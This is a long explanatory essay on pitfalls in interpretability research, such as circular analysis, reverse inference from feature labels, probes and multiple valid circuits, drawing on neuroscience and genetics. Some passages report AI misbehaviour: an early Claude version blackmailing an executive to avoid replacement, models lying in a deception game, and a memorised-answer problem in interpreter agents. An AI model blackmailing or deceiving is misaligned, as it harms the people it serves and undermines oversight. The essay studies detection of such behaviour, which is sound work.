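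In response, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"*, accepted that a properly corrected search of the whole brain is a valid way to find correlations that differ from zero. But they showed that researchers had also drawn conclusions from the size of those correlations. One paper that Lieberman co-wrote had called a brain region a substantially better predictor than a questionnaire because the region "explained" 74% of the variation and the questionnaire 16%. Vul and colleagues also rejected the estimate of 0.12, which came from comparing circular correlations with independent ones. Most of the independent correlations had been published because they were significant, so they were probably inflated too.

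None of the commentators disputed that the circular correlations were too high, and 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 were circular. It is harder to say how much too high they were, because Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis. In that reanalysis, a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 when the researchers used independent data, which reduced the share of variation explained from 66% to 31%.

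Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples. If the true correlation is 0.3 and researchers test 20 people at p < 0.001, the significant correlations will average 0.73. This inflation occurs even if they choose the brain regions by anatomy, as long as they consider only the significant correlations. One study of 14 people found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84, but a follow-up with 53 people found −0.28.

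These explanations are compatible, because the winner's curse requires both noisy estimates and selection. Scanning more people reduces the bias. Measuring the selected voxels in new data removes it, but the new estimate will still be imprecise if the sample is small.

### Keeping selection and measurement apart

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 42% of the papers, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, because the distortion may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim.

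The team also simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, using a proper correction for multiple comparisons, and then compared A with B in the same data. A and B differed significantly (p < 0.05) in 20 of 100 simulations, when about five would be expected by chance. The correction had worked as intended, and the region was real, but some voxels at its edges were included only because noise had raised their response to A.

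The remedy is to select voxels in one part of the data and measure the effect in another. The split has to come before the selection, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed with scans of volunteers who judged either whether pictured objects were animate or whether they were pleasant. The team first selected voxels using all the scans, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. With independent selection, accuracy fell to about 75% for the kind of object and to chance for the task, a difference the circular analysis had hidden.

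The two parts must also have independent noise. Scans taken seconds apart share much of their noise, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend keeping all the scans from a run in the same part. To avoid wasting data, researchers can use cross-validation, repeating the split several times and holding back a different part each time. They have to select the voxels again for every split.

In *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?*, researchers searched half of their data and found that social ideology was negatively correlated with the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. They preregistered this correlation as a prediction, but it failed to replicate in the other half.

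### Choosing and scoring a circuit

A circuit researcher makes the same mistake by choosing edges on a set of prompts and then measuring the circuit's faithfulness on those same prompts. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant edges each have an effect on the logit difference that averages zero across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the researcher averages each edge's effect over 100 prompts and keeps the 100 edges with the highest averages, those edges will appear to contribute about 0.53 in total, or 15% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the name task. This assumes the edges' errors are independent and their effects add up. On new prompts, their contribution would average zero.

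With 10,000 prompts, the spurious contribution would be only about 0.05. When prompts are this easy to produce, researchers can easily reduce the inflation and have little excuse for not measuring it. They can choose the edges on one set of prompts, measure faithfulness on that set and on a new one, and report both scores. A large drop from the first score to the second would show that the first was inflated.

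Testing a circuit on new prompts does not reveal a weakness in the metric. Suppose that the full model gives "Anna" a logit of 15, "Paul" 11.5 and "the" 12, while the circuit gives them 8, 4.9 and 12. The circuit preserves 3.1 of the 3.5 difference between the names, or 89%, but its most likely next word is "the" rather than "Anna". If the researcher chose the edges by their effect on the logit difference, the circuit will keep scoring well on that metric with new prompts. The score measures the logit difference accurately, but it is a misleading guide to how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

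The remedy is to hold back both some prompts and a second metric, such as how often the circuit and the model give the same most likely word. A second metric may still be biased if it is measured on the prompts used to find the circuit. In one of Kriegeskorte and colleagues' simulations, selecting voxels by their total response to two conditions distorted the difference between the conditions, because one condition had more data than the other.

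Researchers can also bias their results by checking a test set too often. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers alternating between looking at their data and testing it, sometimes for months, until they lose track of which came first. Suppose a circuit researcher measures the faithfulness of 20 equally good settings on the test prompts, each with a standard error of 0.02, and reports the highest score. If the errors are independent, that score will be about 0.04 too high on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by settling on a circuit before generating the final test prompts.

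### Why new prompts from the same template are a weak test

Suppose every prompt has the form "When Anna and Paul got to the park, Paul handed the ball to", with different names. The right answer is always the first name in the sentence. A circuit that merely copies the first name will answer correctly on any random half of these prompts, but it will fail on "When Paul and Anna got to the park, Paul handed the ball to". A random split doesn't reveal this flaw because both halves share the same word order, just as randomly splitting scans taken seconds apart leaves shared noise in both halves.

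A harder test has to change whatever the prompts have in common:

| Held back for testing | What it can expose | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| New names in the same template | Edges chosen because of chance features of the prompts | The circuit works on this template |
| A new template | Dependence on word order or phrasing | The circuit works across different wordings |
| A variant of the task, such as "the nurse" and "the pilot" instead of names | A mechanism narrower than its description | The circuit explains a more general ability |
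| Another model | A mechanism peculiar to one network | Different models share the mechanism |

With 15 templates, a researcher can choose edges on 14 and measure faithfulness on the one left out, then repeat this until each template has been left out once. This takes 15 circuit searches, but it shows how much faithfulness varies between templates. To test another model, the researcher has to repeat the search on that model.

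If a circuit scores poorly on a new template or task, the researcher should narrow the claim. The circuit may still be correct for the original prompts, because the model may use a different mechanism for the new ones. The researcher should also check that the model can still do the task, because the faithfulness formula divides by the gap between the model's performance on clean and altered prompts. If that gap is close to zero, the score is meaningless.

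Some interpretability research already holds data out. Researchers usually test probes on examples they did not train on, and MacDiarmid and colleagues went further by building their sleeper-agent detector from prompts without the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested their name circuit by predicting what would happen in a variant of the task where both names were repeated. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend testing explanations on held-out distributions and using several kinds of prompt for activation patching. They describe such guidelines as well known, but say that the field has no widely enforced standards for checking experiments.

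### Naming a feature from its best examples

When researchers name a sparse autoencoder's feature based on the texts that activate it most, they often present the same texts as evidence for the name. Those texts are bound to fit the name because the researchers chose it to fit them.

A simulation by Kriegeskorte and colleagues shows how persuasive such displays can be. They gave 500 imaginary neurons random responses to four conditions and grouped the neurons by the condition that produced the strongest response. Each group's average then showed a clear preference for its own condition, though new data would show none. With random numbers from a normal distribution, the preferred condition averages about one standard deviation above the mean, and the other three about a third of a standard deviation below it.

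Unlike these neurons, a network's features normally show the same activity every time the network processes the same text, so the strongest examples are not products of measurement noise. They may still be unrepresentative. If a feature is active on 10,000 texts and a researcher names it after reading the top 20, the name is based on 0.2% of them, and any 20 texts are likely to have something in common.

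Splitting the texts in half and checking the strongest examples in the other half is therefore not enough. The researcher should also check two rates in the held-out half:

- the share of texts activating the feature, at any strength, that fit the name
- the share of texts fitting the name that activate the feature

A feature's name is too narrow if the feature often responds to text the name doesn't cover, and too broad if the feature often fails to respond to text the name does cover. Lan and colleagues recommend checking for the second problem in particular, because a feature that seems to represent a concept may not respond to some instances of it. Automated interpretability scores partly test whether a name fits, provided that the test texts are new and include more than those that activate the feature most strongly.

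The same problem affects attention heads. Earlier researchers had described a head in Pythia-160M's circuit for choosing names as a "previous-token head", the kind that Trott tracked across seeds. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked the head on 150 examples from a large collection of ordinary text. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label may still describe what the head does in the original task, but it describes the head's general behavior poorly.

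### Automated interpreters and memorised circuits

Haklay and colleagues found the problem with this head while studying whether AI agents can do the work of interpretability researchers. Their agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and a list of the components in a circuit. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, ran experiments such as activation patching, and described the component's function. OpenAI's GPT-5 then tried to match each description to one that human researchers had published. The team used six published circuits, including the one for choosing names in GPT-2 small.

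The agent seemed competitive with the human experts. But when the team asked Claude about the name circuit without any experimental results, it listed the heads by number and described their roles. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. If a model learned the published answer in training, matching that answer is weak evidence that it can interpret a network. The evaluation is then circular, much like testing a classifier on its training data.

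The memorisation was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, its explanations mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and its answers contained mistakes. For some of the other circuits, it could guess plausible roles from the task alone. A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one step, scored about as well as the agent. The agent's extra experiments may have added little, or the test may not have been able to detect what they added.

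To see how much Claude relied on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with randomly shuffled copies. Accuracy on the name circuit hardly changed at lower noise levels but fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone cannot explain the performance. Memory may have helped at the lower levels, but the real pattern may also have remained detectable despite the noise.

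The team also proposed a test that checks the groups against the network itself instead of published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good interpreter should group interchangeable heads together. On the name circuit, the published groups scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. An agent could still score well by recalling the published groups, and the test does not check whether the descriptions are right.

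Splitting the prompts cannot solve this problem, because the answer is already in the model's training data. The circuits have to be new to both the interpreter and the judge. Researchers could use unpublished circuits, or build small networks with known mechanisms and keep the details private. For published circuits, they could ask the model to guess each component's role before giving it any results, and give credit only for improvement on those guesses. They could also shuffle the heads within each layer, adjusting the weights to match. The network would behave exactly as before, but remembering that head 9 in layer 9 is a name mover would no longer help.

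## Inferring a function from activity

Testing on new data can show that a brain region or a neural network feature reliably becomes active in some situation, but not what the activity does. Neuroscientists often inferred its function from what earlier studies had found in the same region. This is an example of reverse inference, which means concluding from a component's activity that a particular process is taking place.

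### Reading a process from a brain region

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, breaks the argument into three steps:

1. In earlier studies, region Z was active when people were engaged in process X.
2. In this study, region Z was active while people did task A.
3. So people doing task A were engaged in process X.

One of his examples is a study that compared rats' brain activity during pup suckling and after cocaine. Regions associated with reward were more active during suckling, so the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

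The conclusion doesn't follow, because other processes may activate the same region. Similarly, the sky is always cloudy when it rains, but if 30% of days are cloudy and 20% are rainy, only two-thirds of cloudy days are rainy. Many brain imaging papers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts later work that showed physical or mental effort activates the same area without any conflict.

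Bayes' rule gives the strength of the inference:

odds of X after seeing activity = odds of X before × P(active | X) / P(active | not X)

The last ratio, the Bayes factor, measures how selective the region is. If the region is active equally often with and without X, the ratio is 1 and the scan doesn't change the odds of X.

Poldrack estimated this ratio for Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe long associated with language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted how often a 20 mm cube in this region was active:

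| Type of comparison | Active | Not active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 166 | 703 | 19% |
| Other | 199 | 2,154 | 8% |

The Bayes factor is about 2.3. If language was 50% likely to be involved before the scan, activity in the region raises that to 69%. If it was 10% likely, activity raises it only to 20%. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence.

Smaller regions were more selective, with a factor of 4.5 for a 4 mm cube and 1.7 for a 40 mm cube. These are rough estimates, because the database reflects what researchers chose to study and its categories are broad. A comparison filed under memory might also involve inner speech, which would make the region look less selective than it is.

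Poldrack did not want researchers to give up reverse inference. It is a legitimate way to estimate a probability if they know the selectivity and the starting odds. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* makes the same case and stresses that the starting odds depend on the task. Researchers can raise those odds with other evidence. In one study Poldrack describes, brain activity suggested that some moral dilemmas engaged emotion more than others, and response times also pointed to emotional conflict.

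The New York Times article "You Love Your iPhone. Literally" skipped these steps when it inferred love from activity in the insula. In 2011, Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to the newspaper that activity there could reflect any of several processes, and that studies of decision making link it more often to negative emotions than to positive ones.

### A feature labelled "deception"

The same arithmetic applies to a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "deception". In an invented example, a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive and 9,900 are honest. The feature is active on 90% of the deceptive answers and 5% of the honest ones, so it is active on 90 and 495 answers respectively. Only 90 of those 585 answers, or about 15%, are deceptive.

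The Bayes factor here is 18, far better than for Broca's area. The inference still fails for most answers because deception is so rare:

| Share of answers that are deceptive | Chance of deception when the feature is active |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Someone who tested the feature on equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers could easily conclude that it is 95% reliable. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* describes this error, the base-rate fallacy, as a reverse inference that ignores the prior probability, and notes that it leads doctors to overdiagnose rare diseases. If 1% of answers are deceptive, the feature would have to be active on fewer than 0.9% of honest answers for its activity to make deception more likely than not.

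The feature could still be useful for screening. A person who read the 585 flagged answers would find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones, and only about one in a thousand of the other 9,415 would be deceptive. But this depends on the 90% detection rate holding for the kinds of deception that matter, and labels alone are weak evidence that it does.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) had language models play a party game in which a secret leader gains by lying about which side it is on. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive while the model lied. In a separate test on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the team turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and none of these changes stopped the lying. Adjusting a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. The team calls its findings preliminary. One possible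 reason is that the labels describe text about deception, which a model doesn't need to produce when it lies.

Features can also be active when the process they are named after is absent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the selected features. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't.

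None of the features met the team's strict definition of a genuine reasoning feature, which rules out any feature that responds to words like "therefore" on their own. Such a feature may still be a decent sign of reasoning in ordinary text, where the words and the reasoning usually occur together, but it will be less selective in text where they don't.

### Readable, used, causal and functional

Saying that a network "has a deception feature" can mean at least four things, each of which needs its own evidence:

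| Claim | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The property is readable | Activity differs between deceptive and honest answers | A probe works on new data and beats a suitable null model |
| The network uses the property | Later layers respond to that difference | Changing only this information changes later activity or answers as predicted |
| The component causes the behaviour | The model lies less without it | Ablation or patching changes how often the model lies |
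| The component performs the named operation | It selects a false answer over a true one | Predictions specific to that operation succeed where rival accounts fail |

Researchers can establish some of these without the others. One attention head or layer may carry many kinds of information, so ablating it can change a behaviour for reasons unrelated to the property a probe reads there. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that an internal variable can have a well-established causal effect even when nobody knows what it represents.

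In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that neuroscientists had to learn these distinctions and that interpretability researchers face the same problem. For example, researchers can read an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

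Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar gap in language models. The study asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, using six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Probes on the models' activity separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers did not, even when measured by how strongly each model favoured "AI" over "human". The table converts Laubrock's median scores into the chance that a random AI text ranks as more AI-like than a random human one, where 50% is guessing:

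| Texts | Probes | Answers of models trained as assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat messages | 83% | 31% |
| Newspaper segments | 97% | 44% |
| Textbook summaries | Over 99% | 49% |

On the chat messages, most of these models treated signs of human writing as signs of AI. They may well use the same stylistic information for other purposes, such as predicting the next word. They were also capable of using it here, since 16 labelled examples improved most of the results.

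Simple word counts also did at least as well as the probes, for much the same reason that probes work on random networks. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chat messages, they ranked the texts the wrong way round in the three models tested. The probes had learned a difference in style within one collection of texts, so even "AI authorship" was too broad a label.

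To test whether a network uses a property, researchers often change its activity along the direction a probe has found. If the network's output doesn't change, the network may not use the property, or the probe may have found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how a probe can find the wrong direction. They trained probes to read people's birth years from the activity of Llama-2-7B as it processed their names. In the activity for one person, they then replaced the value along the probe's direction with the value from someone born in another decade. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move towards the other person's decade.

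An ordinary least-squares probe explained 93% of the variation in birth years, but swapping along its direction left the average squared error, measured in decades, at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A probe with a penalty on large weights explained only 75% of the variation, but swapping along its direction cut the error to 7.1. A direction trained specifically for the swap cut it to 6.4. So the model does use information about birth years, but the most accurate probe's direction barely overlapped with the directions the model uses.

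The reason lies in how a probe sets its weights. Along each main direction in which the activity varies:

weight = covariance with birth year / (variance of the activity + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the size of the penalty, which is zero for ordinary least squares. If the activity hardly varies along some direction, dividing by its tiny variance can turn a chance correlation into a huge weight. The penalty prevents this by keeping the denominator from getting too small. The 93% also overstates how well the probes work, because the team fitted and scored each probe on the same 8,000 prompts. A probe with 4,096 weights would explain about half the variation on those prompts even if it were fitted to random numbers.

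### When an intervention agrees with the label

Interventions sometimes support a label well. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They computed a vector for each emotion from the model's average activity on its stories. They then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities. It tended to prefer activities that evoked the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and avoid those that evoked the "hostile" one (−0.74).

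Inferring a function from these correlations alone would be reverse inference, so the team also added the vectors to the model's activations while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's preference score by an average of 212 Elo points. On the usual scale, that raises the chance of choosing the activity over an equally preferred one from 50% to 77%. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the score by an average of 303 points, which reduces that chance to about 15%. Across 35 emotions, the earlier correlations predicted the effects of adding the vectors (r = 0.85).

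The vectors also respond to more than emotional words. The "afraid" vector became more active as the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking increased, although only the number in the prompt had changed. This is good evidence that the vectors track something like emotional meaning and that the model uses it, but it's weaker evidence for the individual labels. "Pleasant" might describe the "blissful" vector just as well, because the vectors differ most between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and that contrast could account for much of the 0.85.

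Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a test more relevant to safety. An early version of the model blackmailed an executive 22% of the time in scenarios where it was about to be replaced. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. A moderate amount of the "anger" vector also raised it, but with a large amount the model revealed the executive's affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

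These experiments show what the vectors *can* do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that adding a feature may bypass the computation that would normally produce it. To measure how much desperation contributes to the original 22%, researchers would have to remove the naturally occurring activity and see how far the rate falls.

### From causal relevance to causal role

Even a component that clearly affects a behaviour may not do what its label suggests. Hu and colleagues describe an example in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one of the brain regions involved in song immediately disrupts the birds' singing, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. This recovery suggests that the region is not essential for producing song. Hu and colleagues attribute the immediate disruption to the effect of sudden silencing on downstream circuits.

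Ablation in a neural network can exaggerate a component's role in the same way, by giving later layers an input they would not normally receive. It can also hide a component's role. A network with fixed weights cannot relearn a task as a bird might, but its other components can compensate within the same run, as other heads did when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers.

Comparing several interventions can reveal backups that a single intervention would not. When researchers silenced a motor area in one half of the brain in mice preparing to move, they disturbed the preparatory activity, but it quickly recovered. When they silenced the area in both halves, the activity did not recover before the mice had to move. Apparently, either half can restore the other's activity. The equivalent in a neural network is to ablate suspected backups both separately and together.

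The direction of an effect can also rule out a label. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They removed 16 sparse autoencoder features that both the probe and the model's answers were sensitive to, and 90 of 800 answers flipped. If those features had been making the model deceive, removing them should have made its answers more accurate. But accuracy did not improve, and 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the features carry evidence in favour of answering "True".

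*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a guide to assessing such claims, describes going from "this head is in the circuit" to "this head is a name mover" as the most common silent overclaim in the field. Wang and colleagues' copying tests support the name mover label more than patching alone would. Another test would be to redirect a head's attention to a different name. If the head copies names, that name's logit should rise, while the logits of names it does not attend to should change much less.

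Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state the operation they think a component performs, then predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, what it will change and what it will leave alone. Suppose someone claims that a component controls whether a model lies. If the claim is right, removing the component should make the model more truthful when it has an incentive to lie, without changing its answers when it has none. If the model starts answering "False" more often in both situations, the component affects its answers but the claim is wrong.

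## When several explanations fit equally well

A larger sample reduces noise and new data can expose a circular analysis, but neither can distinguish between two explanations that predict exactly the same data. Geneticists face this problem with most of the associations they find, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. If two neighbouring alleles always occur together, they will be equally common among patients, and even a study of ten million people cannot show which one affects the disorder. A GWAS hit therefore marks a region of the genome that may contain dozens of candidate variants.

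### Fine-mapping

Geneticists narrow down the candidates by fine-mapping, which gives each variant in the region a probability of being the cause. The simplest version assumes that exactly one variant has an effect and that all were equally likely beforehand. The odds between two variants then depend on their z-scores, where z is the estimated effect divided by its standard error:

odds of variant 1 over variant 2 ≈ e^((z₁² − z₂²) / 2)

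The result is usually a credible set, the smallest group of variants whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%.

Suppose variant 1 is the cause, and variant 2 has no effect itself but has a correlation of r with variant 1. If their z-scores are z₁ and z₂, then z₂ will be about r × z₁. When z₁ is 5.45, just enough to pass the GWAS threshold, and r² is 0.98, the odds in favor of variant 1 are typically about 1.35 to 1, or 57% against 43%. With ten times as many people, z₁² is ten times as large and the odds rise to about 20 to 1. If r² is exactly 1, the odds are 1 to 1 however many people take part. Geneticists then need a different kind of evidence, such as a population in which the two variants don't always occur together, or an experiment that edits one of them in living cells.

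An explanation is identifiable if ideal data would single it out from the alternatives. Several explanations can fit equally well because the evidence is too limited. Only one of the two linked variants affects the disorder, for example, and the study cannot show which, though a new kind of evidence can settle the question. Several explanations can also fit because the system contains redundant causes. If two genes each produce enough of some protein, losing either one does no harm, and the correct explanation includes both.

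### Two pathways, each sufficient alone

The smallest network with redundant causes has two pathways, A and B, which each carry a signal of 1. The output adds the signals but cannot exceed 1:

output = min(1, A + B)

| Pathway A | Pathway B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1 |
| Removed | Intact | 1 |
| Intact | Removed | 1 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 |

If pathways A and B can each produce a behavior alone, removing either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will give both a score of zero. ACDC will delete whichever pathway it tests first and keep the other, so the circuit it finds depends on the test order. Both possible circuits are perfectly faithful but have no overlap (a Jaccard index of zero), and testing more prompts would not change that.

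Edge attribution patching also misses both pathways. Slightly changing either signal leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is zero. Averaging the gradient between the altered and the clean input gives each pathway a score of 0.5, because the output responds to both signals over the lower half of that range. Removing both pathways together would also reveal them, but GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, too many to test one by one.

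The order of testing matters in real models too. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC on the name task in GPT-2 small, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every run.

Both pathways in the small network are always active. In other cases, a backup does little until another component fails, as with the heads that took over when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe similar self-repair in work by McGrath and colleagues, who named it the Hydra effect. When McGrath and colleagues ablated important attention heads, other heads contributed more. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by recording B before and after removing A. If B's signal rises, B is a backup. B normally contributes little to the network's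 answer, but disabling the behaviour requires removing both A and B.

### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation and count how many passed the field's usual tests. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

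The team found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value always matched the neuron's activity. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average. They also worked in reverse, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways in total.

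This can happen even with a single neuron. Suppose it adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. If the researcher counts both 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. If only 2 counts as "on", it is an AND gate. Both interpretations fit all four possible inputs, so more data would not help the researcher choose between them. The ambiguity comes from the loose criterion, not from redundancy in the neuron. A stricter criterion might be based on whether the next layer treats an activity of 1 more like 0 or more like 2.

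No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, which constrain an explanation far less than thousands of varied prompts would. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. Many of the 85 circuits may also differ only by an unnecessary connection. Still, the problem also occurs with real data. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

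### When a patch activates an unused route

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction in a component's activity. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even when this changes the answer as expected, the model may not use that direction.

Suppose a component's activity consists of two numbers. The first depends on which name comes first in the prompt, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second could change the answer but is zero on every prompt. The activity is (4, 0) on prompt A and (0, 0) on prompt B. Copying either number from A to B has no effect on the answer, because nothing reads the first and the second is the same in both. Now the researcher patches along the diagonal between them:

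patched activity = b + ((a − b) · v) v

Here a and b are the activities on the two prompts, and v is the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The result is (2, 2). The second number, normally zero, is now 2, and the answer changes. A probe along the diagonal would also distinguish the two prompts, since they differ along it. Yet the model does not normally use this direction.

Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find such a direction in a real model. It was in an MLP layer and seemed to encode the position of the names in the indirect object task, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the name circuit. They found the same effect when a model recalled facts. MLPs are especially prone to it because their hidden layer is typically four times as wide as their output, so at least three-quarters of its directions affect nothing later in the model. Activity along those directions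 can still vary with the property of interest, and a search for any direction that changes the answer can combine one of them with a dormant direction.

A researcher can check for this by removing the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers and patching along what remains. In the example, only the second number remains, and the effect disappears. Makelov and colleagues also report a direction in the residual stream that encodes the names' positions and that held up when they tested its role in the model's computation.

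According to Méloux and colleagues, the developers of the search method replied that the directions it finds still let researchers predict and control the model. That is a good reason to use these directions for control, but it does not support the claim that the model itself relies on them.

### Two accounts of the same network

Rival explanations can also turn out to be incomplete descriptions of one mechanism. Several teams have studied small networks that learn group operations, such as combining two reorderings of five objects into one. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that these networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. A year later, Stander and colleagues studied the same model and task and concluded that the network relies on cosets, which are sets of reorderings such as all those that move the first object to third place.

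Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the network learns a small set of vectors that each matrix only rearranges, a structure both teams had overlooked. For five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. This structure connects the two accounts because the reorderings that carry a given vector to the same place form a coset.

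Wu and colleagues tested their account by turning it into a proof. A program uses the network's weights and the explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every pair. A wrong or incomplete explanation lowers the guarantee, possibly to zero. For networks trained on five objects, the program ran three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of them. The team could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

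More than half of the networks fell short of 95%, so the explanation may still be incomplete for them, and even a strong guarantee does not rule out another explanation that works equally well. But the proof has to account for the weights and every possible input, which leaves fewer alternative explanations than a faithfulness score on a sample of prompts does. Because these networks had only one hidden layer, it is unclear whether anyone can produce such a proof for a language model.

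### Nearly separate circuits for choosing names

Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for multiple circuits for the name task. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each produced the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. The team concluded that a discovered circuit is one of many valid mechanisms for the task, all present in the model during normal operation.

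However, these circuits do not behave like the independent pathways A and B. When the team removed either circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though most of the other circuit was still there. The model may therefore rely heavily on the few edges the circuits share. When the team kept only the edges common to many circuits, the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time with as few as 11 edges. Two circuits can therefore have a Jaccard index close to zero and still depend on the same few edges.

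The smallest circuit had three edges, running from the input to the first MLP, from there to an attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. It produced the right name 86.7% of the time. In the full model, cutting any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%.

Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one of the two that work *against* the right answer. It probably succeeds here because the three-edge circuit supplies no query or key, so the head attends to every token equally. If it lowers the score of any name it attends to, it will lower the repeated name's score twice and the right name's score once. The circuit would then get the right answer in a way that the full model may never use, since there the head does receive a query and a key.

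Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is dispensable. When they separated the prompts by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits for each group without any of the three edges. But within each group the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit can choose correctly by position alone. When the prompts were mixed together and the three edges were excluded, the search found no circuit more than 80% accurate.

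### One mechanism or many?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, the model should continue with D. They kept the task the same but varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands from rare to very common and a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with three separate draws of prompts per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

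Circuits from different bands overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.37 to 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more, by 0.013 to 0.032, so the differences between bands are little evidence that the models process rare and common words differently. Edges found in only one band were also useful in the others. When the team added them to the edges common to all the conditions, they improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81–97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

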